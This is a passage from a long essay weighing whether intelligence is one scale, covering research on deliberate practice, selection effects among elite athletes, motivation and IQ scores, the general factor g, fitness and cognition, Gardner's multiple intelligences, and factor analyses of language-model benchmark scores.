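Ericsson (2016), in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice Versus Identifying Optimal Practice*, replied that most of these hours were not deliberate practice, by which he meant individual training that a coach or teacher designs, with immediate feedback. The sports studies often counted group sessions, play and competition, and one also measured time spent watching games on television. In that study, the correlations between different activities and performance ranged from −0.51 to 0.62, and Macnamara and colleagues used the average, 0.17. Ericsson objected that their analysis left out correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 from two studies of individual coaching.

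He has a point about the television, but the wider objection makes less difference than he suggests. When Macnamara and colleagues removed every study that had mixed practice with play or competition, the 18% fell to 17%. They had excluded one of Ericsson's two examples, a study of rhythmic gymnasts he co-wrote, because they calculated its correlation as 1.15, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Including it would have raised the figure for elite athletes from 1% to 8%. In their reply, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), they accused Ericsson of "contradictions, omissions, and errors", but agreed with him that researchers should follow athletes over time.

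The 1% figure is the weakest part of the analysis. It comes from only six estimates and 228 athletes, and a real effect can be hard to detect in a group of similar people. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, so height may be a poor predictor of which of them are best, although it helped most of them become professionals. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes two studies in which links between experts' traits and their skill appeared once the sample included enough of the very best. Practice may therefore matter more at the top than 1% suggests.

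Neither side's percentages measure how much Witten would have gained by training, though. If every child in a school practised the piano for exactly 1,000 hours, practice would account for none of the differences in how well they played, yet none of them could have played without it. The percentages do show that people who practise for similar lengths of time reach very different levels of skill. Macnamara and colleagues also cite research in which genes accounted for about half of the differences in how much people's maximum oxygen uptake improved with endurance training. Ericsson accepts that training can't change height, but says nobody has conclusively identified a gene that explains who becomes an expert.

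Later work on sprinting fits the case against the strong version. *The Training and Development of Elite Sprint Performance*, a research review, reports that most year-to-year changes in elite sprinters' performance are smaller than the effects of things like wind, temperature and timing methods. It also reports that nearly all training experiments make people faster, which has led many to assume that speed is easy to improve.

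### Champions who were not child stars

Some recent evidence seems more encouraging for late starters. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in fields including sport, science, classical music and chess. It found that 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and that 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. World-class athletes had started their main sport later, and practised it less, than athletes who were only among the best in their country. On average they had also played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

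That doesn't make Witten a plausible sprinter. A girl who misses the junior world championships may still be the fastest runner her school has ever had, and Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that many future champions were already ahead of most of their peers. Juniors who competed internationally had 49 times the odds of doing so as adults, compared with other young athletes. Most adult internationals came from the second group only because it included more than 99% of young athletes.

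Critics also doubt one of the main conclusions, that the very best of the top performers tended to perform worse than the others when young. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a coach scores 100 athletes from 1 to 3, once as juniors and again as adults. Sixty get the same score both times, 20 at each level. Another 32 move by one point, with eight going from 1 to 2, eight from 2 to 1, eight from 2 to 3, and eight from 3 to 2. The last eight move by two points, four up and four down. An elite squad then admits everyone whose two scores total at least five.

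| Junior score | Average adult score, all athletes | Average adult score, squad only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Nobody qualifies |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Although better juniors become better adults among athletes as a whole, the weaker juniors within the squad are the better adults, because an athlete with a modest junior record could get in only by becoming excellent later. This reversal occurs only if junior results help athletes join the squad, as they plausibly do where clubs and universities select early.

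Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of performance and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme. They rejected both because neither would turn a positive relationship into a negative one. Selection of the kind Nivard describes would do that. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* used simulations and long-term records from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse such relationships. We therefore can't conclude that playing several sports, or improving slowly, helps to make a champion. The more modest finding that people can reach the top without having been child stars still holds.

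### What a mathematician would bring to a novel

Nobody has done comparable research on novelists, so the evidence about Witten's chances as a novelist is indirect. The search terms in the earlier review by Macnamara and two colleagues included "art" and "writing", but in 2016 Macnamara and colleagues still listed the arts as a field for others to investigate.

The most useful theory comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. According to his investment theory, people develop crystallised intelligence by applying their fluid intelligence to learning. Their reasoning ability affects how quickly they learn, while their interests, schooling and free time determine what they learn. Schoolchildren study much the same subjects, so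 one test can compare them fairly well. Adults go into different occupations, and a test that suits an engineer will miss most of what a lawyer knows.

Phillip Ackerman built on this idea, arguing that tests given to adults overlook most of their intelligence because they leave out the specialised knowledge that adults spend decades acquiring. He called this knowledge the "dark matter" of adult intelligence. In a study published in 2000, he tested 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 on their reasoning, their vocabulary and their knowledge of many fields in the sciences, humanities and social sciences. He also asked about their personalities and interests. Older participants tended to do worse at abstract reasoning but knew more about most subjects. People's interests helped to predict which fields they knew about, though general ability also mattered.

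These results are correlations, and people may become interested in a subject because they are already good at it. Knowing about literature is also very different from writing it. But investment theory gives a reasonable picture of a great mathematician who takes up fiction. He would bring exceptional reasoning and very little of what novelists know, such as how to pace a chapter or make a character speak convincingly. He could spend fifty years closing the gap if he started at 20, though he would have far less time for mathematics. If he started at 70, he would be competing with people who had been working at fiction all their lives.

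Witten probably did have some interest in writing. His first degree was in history, and he wrote political journalism before he turned to physics. This suggests that he was better than average with words and chose to put his effort elsewhere, though it isn't evidence that he could have written a great novel.

Investment theory doesn't predict how much skill a person will gain from the hours they put in. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study in which chess players needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach master level. At three hours a day, the quickest would take less than three years and the slowest more than 21. According to Lombardo and Deaner, other players had still not become masters after 25,000 hours. Two people equally interested in chess, or presumably in fiction, can therefore end up with very different abilities.

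Music is the closest art form with good evidence. In a study of more than 10,000 twins, which Macnamara and colleagues also describe, identical twins who had practised for very different lengths of time did about equally well on tests of musical aptitude. Ericsson objects that hardly any of the participants were experts. When he looked for serious musicians in another twin study, of more than 850 pairs, he found only two identical pairs in which both twins had done well in national competitions. His objection limits what the twin studies can show about concert pianists, but the studies still count against the idea that anyone could acquire a musician's ear by wanting it enough.

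The review by Güllich and colleagues contains some encouraging evidence for a physicist who also writes. Nobel laureates in the sciences had more pursuits outside their own discipline, including arts and music, than scientists who had won lesser honours. In one dataset, which compared 510 laureates with 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the American National Academy of Sciences, laureates had two such pursuits on average. Another dataset covered 911 operas by 59 famous composers. A composer's operas were more successful if he had already written a lot of music of all kinds, but less successful if he had written many operas of the same type. The doubts about selection apply here too. Painting at weekends also doesn't make a laureate a world-class painter, so the finding shows only that scientific talent leaves room for other interests, without showing that it carries over to them.

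### Trying harder on an intelligence test

Interest might also directly affect scores on intelligence tests. If people score much better when they care about the result, a low score could often reflect boredom, and psychologists would have trouble separating intelligence from motivation.

For years the standard evidence that rewards raise IQ scores was a 2011 paper by the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues. It combined 46 samples, totaling 2,008 people, in which some participants got a reward for doing well. Bet On It's *What Is IQ* quotes the main result, an improvement of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reported a benefit of about four points for people with above-average scores and almost 15 for people with below-average scores.

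The journal retracted the paper behind that result in 2025. Some of the data came from Stephen Breuning, whose research was fraudulent, as Warne (2025) explains in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, written for a company that sells an intelligence test. In the retraction notice, quoted in *Is trying harder enough*, Duckworth and colleagues give a new estimate without the bad data. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 points, and it might be zero.

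Another weakness of the original analysis was that only two of its 46 samples consisted of adults, as Gignac (2018) pointed out. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, he gave 99 adult volunteers a set of intelligence tests twice, once with a payment for doing well and once without, and varied which came first. The volunteers reported trying harder when paid, but the money had no statistically significant effect on their scores.

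Bates and Gignac followed this in 2022 with three larger experiments, in which they randomly chose who would be offered money.

| Research | Participants | Gain from a reward, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues, original estimate | 2,008, mostly children | Almost 10 |
| Duckworth and colleagues, corrected estimate | Fewer, after removing bad data | About 2.4, possibly zero |
| Gignac | 99 adults | No significant gain |
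| Bates and Gignac | 1,201 adults | About 2.5, not significant in any single experiment |

Bates and Gignac did find that people who reported more effort scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of about 0.28 among 3,007 people. Since paying people made so little difference, this may be partly because people who find the questions manageable have more reason to keep trying. PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) describes newer experiments by Bates, including one with more than 1,200 adults. In an earlier one of these, a reward again made people more willing to work hard, but their scores on spatial puzzles stayed the same.

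One explanation is that most volunteers are already trying. *What Is IQ* recounts a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen about why IQ tests predict people's lives so well when nobody pays them for a high score. Cowen's answer was that people try out of pride. If so, the experiments show only that extra motivation raises scores little when people already have an ordinary amount. They don't show what happens when somebody doesn't care at all, like the child who did Raven's matrices without any inclination to, and anyone can score nearly zero by refusing to answer.

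The experiments also last only an hour or so, while the reader's complaint about Witten is about his whole life. A reward can get someone to use the reasoning ability they already have, but it can't give them the knowledge they would have acquired if they had cared about fiction since they were ten.

### What this does to the dilemma

If ability means achievement, the evidence makes the definition look worse. Ordinary differences in motivation seem to change an adult's test score by two or three points at most, but differences in interest over decades lead equally able people to know completely different things. A measure of intelligence that counted achievements across many domains would mostly record how people had chosen to spend their time.

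On the conditional reading, the definition counts only what Witten would have achieved if he had tried, and as a sprinter he would almost certainly have fallen far short of world class. This reading correctly implies that a lack of interest was the only obstacle for people like Meriwether, who had the speed before he took up sprinting.

Neither side has enough evidence to show whether Witten could have become a great novelist. With a lifetime's interest in fiction, he could very probably have learned to write it competently, since he had the reasoning ability and some record as a writer. Great novelists are rare even among gifted people who devote their lives to writing, so he probably wouldn't have become one, but it isn't absurd to think he might have.

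## Whether ability in one domain predicts ability in others

Witten's ability in physics is evidence about his chances as a novelist only if the two abilities tend to go together. If abilities in different domains were unrelated, a single total for intelligence could still be calculated, but it would not predict how a person would do at a particular task.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, including tests that seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or g, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, and some evidence of it in mice.

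A common way to extract g is principal component analysis:

1. Give several tests to many people, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise we could inflate the total just by using bigger weights.)

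The first principal component is a weighted total of test scores, and it serves as a measure of g. The tests that correlate most strongly with the others get the largest weights.

The stronger the correlations, the more of the variation the total captures. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.72 between the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. With those two tests, the first component would explain 86% of the variance. But it would explain 50% even if the two tests were unrelated, so a high percentage means little when there are few tests. With ten tests, it would explain 10% if they were unrelated and 46% if every pair correlated at 0.4.

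In humans, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error. The g scores from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so they rank people in nearly the same order. The psychologist John Carroll used a large survey of such studies to draw up a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

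### Decathletes and specialists

Even when abilities are strongly correlated, a brilliant mathematician can be much less brilliant at something else. Suppose someone is four standard deviations above average in mathematics, as about one person in 30,000 is. If abilities follow a bell curve, the person's expected level in another ability is four standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the two.

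| Correlation with mathematics | Expected level in the other ability | Chance of also being one in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | About one in 500 | About 5% |
| 0.50 | Top 2% | About 1% |
| 0.25 | Top 16% | About 0.1% |
| 0 | Average | About 0.003% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between ability in theoretical physics and ability in novel-writing. It is probably below 0.72, since answering questions about a passage is very different from writing a good book. So we should expect a great physicist who took up fiction to be better at it than most people, but not to be a great novelist. These correlations also describe people's abilities after the education they happen to have had. Investment theory suggests that a lifetime spent on fiction could have made the physicist a much better novelist.

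In the forum post *IQ and Magnus Carlsen, Leo Messi and the Decathlon*, ragintumbleweed (2017) compares IQ to a score in the decathlon, an athletics contest with ten events. ragintumbleweed imagines an "athletic quotient" based on the decathlon and guesses that the footballer Messi would be somewhere in the top 2% of the population. That score would not explain why he was the best footballer in the world, which had more to do with his agility in tight spaces and his ball control. Similarly, Carlsen was the best chess player, but ragintumbleweed thinks some of his rivals probably had higher IQs. On this view, people with the very highest IQs are like decathletes, while the people we call geniuses are like athletes who excel in a single event.

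Witten fits this description well. The comparison also explains why we can call someone a great athlete without expecting them to win at every sport.

But ragintumbleweed also argues that intelligence is a composite, like athleticism, rather than a single characteristic, like height. The commenter gwern replied that Carlsen's example can't show this. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, the person who ranks first on one usually doesn't rank first on the other, at least in a large population. The best basketball player isn't the tallest, although height is real and helps a lot. Height is also less simple than it seems, since people differ in the proportions of their legs, arms and necks.

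The reply is right about Carlsen, and the table shows the same effect. But gwern also claimed that a correlation of 0.25 between IQ and success would mean that IQ explained most of the variation in success. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which here is only about 6%. A correlation would have to be above 0.7 to explain half. General ability can therefore be the best single predictor of success in a field and still leave most of the differences unexplained.

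Garry Kasparov reportedly scored 135 on an IQ test. Astral Codex Ten suggests it is reasonable to be surprised that the best chess player in the world scored no higher than some professors at the local university, and also that a man who stood out only for chess scored in the top 1% on a test of something else.

### Where sprinting belongs

Unlike the decathlon, IQ tests don't include a 100-metre race. If sprinting speed correlated with mental test scores as strongly as those scores correlate with each other, leaving sprinting out would be hard to justify on statistical grounds.

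*Cardiovascular fitness is associated with cognition in young adulthood* (Åberg et al., 2009), the largest study of fitness and intelligence, used the records of 1,221,727 Swedish male conscripts who took physical and mental tests when they enlisted at 18. Men with better endurance on an exercise bicycle tended to have higher intelligence scores, with a regression coefficient of 0.172 after adjustment for other differences. Muscle strength was not associated with mental performance.

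The regression coefficient means that one extra unit of fitness went with an extra 0.172 units of intelligence. Its size depends on the units, unlike that of a correlation. If the two scales had about the same spread, fitness would account for roughly 3% of the differences in intelligence.

The link with endurance also held within pairs of identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. Åberg and colleagues attributed at least 80% of the association to influences that the twins didn't share, and suggested that exercise may improve mental performance. But comparing twins can't rule out that a healthier or more diligent twin both trains and studies more.

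Sprinting depends more on explosive strength than on endurance, so the result for muscle strength is more relevant. *Association of Physical Fitness with Intelligence and Academic Achievement in Adolescents* also reports that endurance is related to general intelligence, but muscle strength and flexibility are not.

Two smaller studies of children used tests that are closer to sprinting. In *Childhood Physical Fitness as a Predictor of Cognition and Mental Health*, researchers timed children running back and forth over five metres, ten times, at the start and end of an eight-year period. Faster children scored slightly better on mental tests at the end. The standing long jump, a good measure of explosive power, had no clear relationship with the scores. *Associations between Fluid Intelligence and Physical Fitness in School Children* reports that, among 129 children, speed and agility predicted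 scores on one reasoning test, while throwing a heavy ball predicted scores on another. If physical speed were strongly connected with reasoning, we would expect it to predict scores on both tests.

Coordination is more closely related to mental ability than strength is. Ree and Carretta (1995), in *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests*, compared the scores of 354 American air force recruits on four written tests with their skill at tasks such as using two joysticks to keep a circle on a moving aeroplane. The average correlation was about 0.13, or 0.26 after correcting for the air force having already turned away people with low written scores. On average, the written tests correlated 0.82 with g and the joystick tests 0.34, so g accounted for about 67% of the differences in scores on a typical written test and 12% on a typical joystick test. The joystick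 tests also had a general factor of their own.

Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999) found a much stronger relationship in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*. They gave 161 young adults a wide range of tests with joysticks and pedals, and the general factor behind these tests had a correlation of 0.67 with working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind. The correlation was higher partly because a factor leaves out the peculiarities and errors of each test, which weaken ordinary correlations. The tasks were also new to the participants, who had to work out and remember what to do. Improvement with practice was mostly a separate matter, though it was somewhat related to mental speed.

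| Physical ability | People tested | Relationship with mental ability |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance on a bicycle | 1,221,727 men aged 18 | Coefficient of 0.172 |
| Muscle strength | The same men | None |
| Short shuttle run | 189 children | Coefficient of 0.164, in favour of faster runners |
| Standing long jump | 191 children | Coefficient of 0.097, possibly zero |
| Joystick tests, taken singly | 354 recruits | Average correlation of 0.26 |
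| General factor in joystick and pedal tests | 161 young adults | Correlation of 0.67 with working memory |

*When Fine is Large and Gross is Small* (2026) combines many studies of children and adolescents. Academic and mental skills had an average correlation of 0.302 with fine motor skills, such as using the fingers precisely, and 0.170 with gross motor skills, which involve large movements of the body.

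Skills that involve large body movements also correlate with one another. In a study of 732 children, *Relations between gross motor skills and executive functions*, a single factor explained 48.2% of the variance in scores on four tests: jumping sideways, moving sideways, balancing backwards and handling a ball. If the tests had been uncorrelated, a single factor would have explained 25%.

None of these researchers timed adults over 100 metres, so the evidence about sprinting is indirect. It suggests that sprinting speed is at most weakly related to the cluster of mental abilities, and that Witten's ability in physics is almost no guide to how fast he can sprint. The twin with better coordination is a less clear case than the twin with faster legs, because coordination overlaps with g.

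### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite against a single scale of intelligence, would reject g as the test of which abilities belong together. In 1983 he proposed that people have several relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, and two personal ones, for understanding others and oneself. He later added one for recognising kinds of plants, animals and other things in nature. Bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence is the skill in controlling movement and handling objects that dancers, surgeons and athletes use.

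Gardner looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy while leaving others intact, that some prodigies and savants have to an extraordinary degree, and that have their own course of development. A stroke, for example, can take away someone's speech but leave them able to find their way around a city. He didn't rely mainly on test correlations, because he thought ordinary tests favour language and logic.

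Gardner's theory handles the novelist example much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view does, since Witten can have extraordinary logical-mathematical intelligence and ordinary linguistic intelligence. The sprinting example is less straightforward because Gardner's bodily intelligence is about skilled control, which covers a gymnast's routine more clearly than a sprinter's raw leg power. So even someone who accepts a bodily intelligence doesn't have to say that the faster twin is more intelligent.

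Psychologists who study g reply that several of Gardner's intelligences aren't independent. Scores on linguistic, mathematical and spatial tests correlate with one another, as the SAT figure illustrates for the first two. Carroll's hierarchy includes separate verbal and spatial abilities below g, so a person can be much better at one than the other even if g exists.

Evidence from brain damage is also compatible with g. In the forum thread *Let's Talk About Intelligence*, a commenter points out that the brain's specialised regions are made of the same sorts of cells. A mutation that made those cells work better could improve every region at once, while an injury to one region could still destroy a single ability. Brain injuries can therefore show that abilities have separate parts, but not that the abilities are uncorrelated across people.

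Gardner has a stronger case for bodily and musical ability, which seem less closely tied to g. His critics usually say that these are talents, not intelligences. Gardner has answered that he doesn't mind the word "talent" as long as people also use it for skill with language and numbers. Correlations can't settle this dispute, because both sides can agree on how strongly skill at dancing correlates with skill at algebra and still disagree about whether to call dancing a talent or an intelligence.

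### A cause or a summary

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or with a particular brain network. If any of these views is roughly right, a great mathematician has an advantage that would also help in writing fiction, though it might be only one of many things a novelist needs.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate even if no single general ability affects them all. For example, the mind might contain 100 small, unrelated processes, and a person's score on a test might be the sum of how well 60 of them work. Two tests that each draw on 60 processes at random would share about 36, so the correlation between their scores would be about 36/60, or 0.6.

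Abilities might also strengthen one another as a child grows up. A child who reads well can learn mathematics from books, and a child who reasons well can follow harder books. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the well-established statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern but whose existence is not well established.

Astral Codex Ten argues that "intelligence" can be a useful word whether or not intelligence has an essence, and compares it with "strength". We say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother because he would win at lifting, boxing, wrestling and nearly every similar contest, and we don't need to believe in an essence of strength to say so. Grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, close to the 0.72 for the two parts of the SAT. If arm strength, grip strength and success in fights were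 all unrelated, the word "strength" would be useless. Close comparisons of intelligence, such as between Einstein and Beethoven, may have no objective answer, as with comparisons of health.

This defends the word well for most comparisons between people, but a summary works worst for the people in the sprinting objection. A single score describes an all-rounder fairly well, but it leaves out how far the best abilities of someone like Witten exceed his others, which is most of what is interesting about his abilities.

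Personality research gives another reason for caution about treating a statistical factor as a thing. A commenter in *Let's Talk About Intelligence* cites research on a general factor of personality, which runs from anxious, withdrawn and disagreeable to stable, sociable and kind. This factor explains about 45% of the variance, roughly as much as g does on IQ tests, but few people would conclude that personality is a substance everyone has some amount of.

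### AI systems that take the same tests

Researchers can use language models to check whether a general factor also appears in minds that differ from ours. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems) as a test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier factor analyses of language models. Ilić and Gignac found one factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling. The largest accounted for only 33% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. When factors overlap like this, much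 of the variance that a single general factor would explain is spread across all three.

Later analyses have mostly supported a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science), one component explained 90% of the variance.

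| Models | Benchmarks | Variance that the largest factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| 591 (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | About 66% |
| 156 | 10 | 75% |
| 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |
| 4, all from September 2024 or later | 4 | 64% |

The 90% is partly due to later models being better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. The figure was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next six months, and 64% for four released after that, when companies had begun to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Krakauer thinks that AI abilities are becoming more varied rather than converging on a single general one. He may be right, but as he acknowledges, four models are far too few to show it. Three components are enough to reproduce any set of scores from four models, so the largest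 had to explain at least a third.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides. But the method itself produces an average of roughly −0.25 when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights. Subtracting the general factor then makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a high remaining score on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, while arithmetic and advanced science had a correlation of −0.80.

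*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise describes one general factor, along with some correlations between tests that this factor doesn't explain. For example, a test of general knowledge had an additional correlation with a test of arithmetic, probably because some of the general knowledge questions involve mathematics.

A factor that explains three quarters of the variance on these benchmarks may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the result as a limitation, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The models also learn from much the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that such scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence. None of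 the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure involves running or writing a novel.

A general factor describes how abilities correlate across a population, not the structure of any one mind. In a group made up half of chess programs and half of translation programs, skill at chess would correlate negatively and strongly with skill at translation, and adding the two scores together would hide the fact that each program can do only one of the tasks. Adding Deep Blue to a group of people would weaken the correlation between chess and other abilities without making any of those people less intelligent.

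So a single score can work well for humans, and perhaps for language models of similar design, but fail for a mixture of people, animals, robots and chess programs. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure such a mixture, and evidence from humans can't justify a single scale for it.

### What correlations leave undecided

In humans, correlations between abilities can show which ones form a natural group. Mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning belong together, coordination is a borderline case, and muscle strength appears to be outside the group. This supports treating sprinting and novel-writing differently, since a novelist needs verbal ability and reasoning, which are both in the group.

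Correlations between tests don't establish that "intelligence" ought to mean whatever those tests measure. One commenter in *Let's Talk About Intelligence* remarked that all reasonable intelligence tests correlate, and another replied that a test that didn't correlate wouldn't count as reasonable. If psychologists drop tests that don't fit, the group that remains partly reflects their earlier decisions about what intelligence is. The high correlations between different sets of tests are impressive, but their designers had similar ideas about what to include.

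An ability can also correlate with intelligence without being part of it. In Sweden, people with more endurance on a bicycle tended to have higher test scores, but few people would call strong lungs a form of intelligence. Suppose that in some country only rich children had enough food and a good school. Height, leg strength and reasoning might then be closely correlated, but running there would not take any more intellect than it does in Sweden. If the country later fed and taught all its children, the correlations would fall, and it would be strange to say that running had stopped being a mental ability.

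An ability could also count as part of intelligence without predicting other abilities. If skill at composing music did not correlate with any other mental ability, researchers would have good reason to report it separately from IQ. Many people would still call a great composer's work a product of intelligence, because composing involves inventing, comparing and revising ideas.
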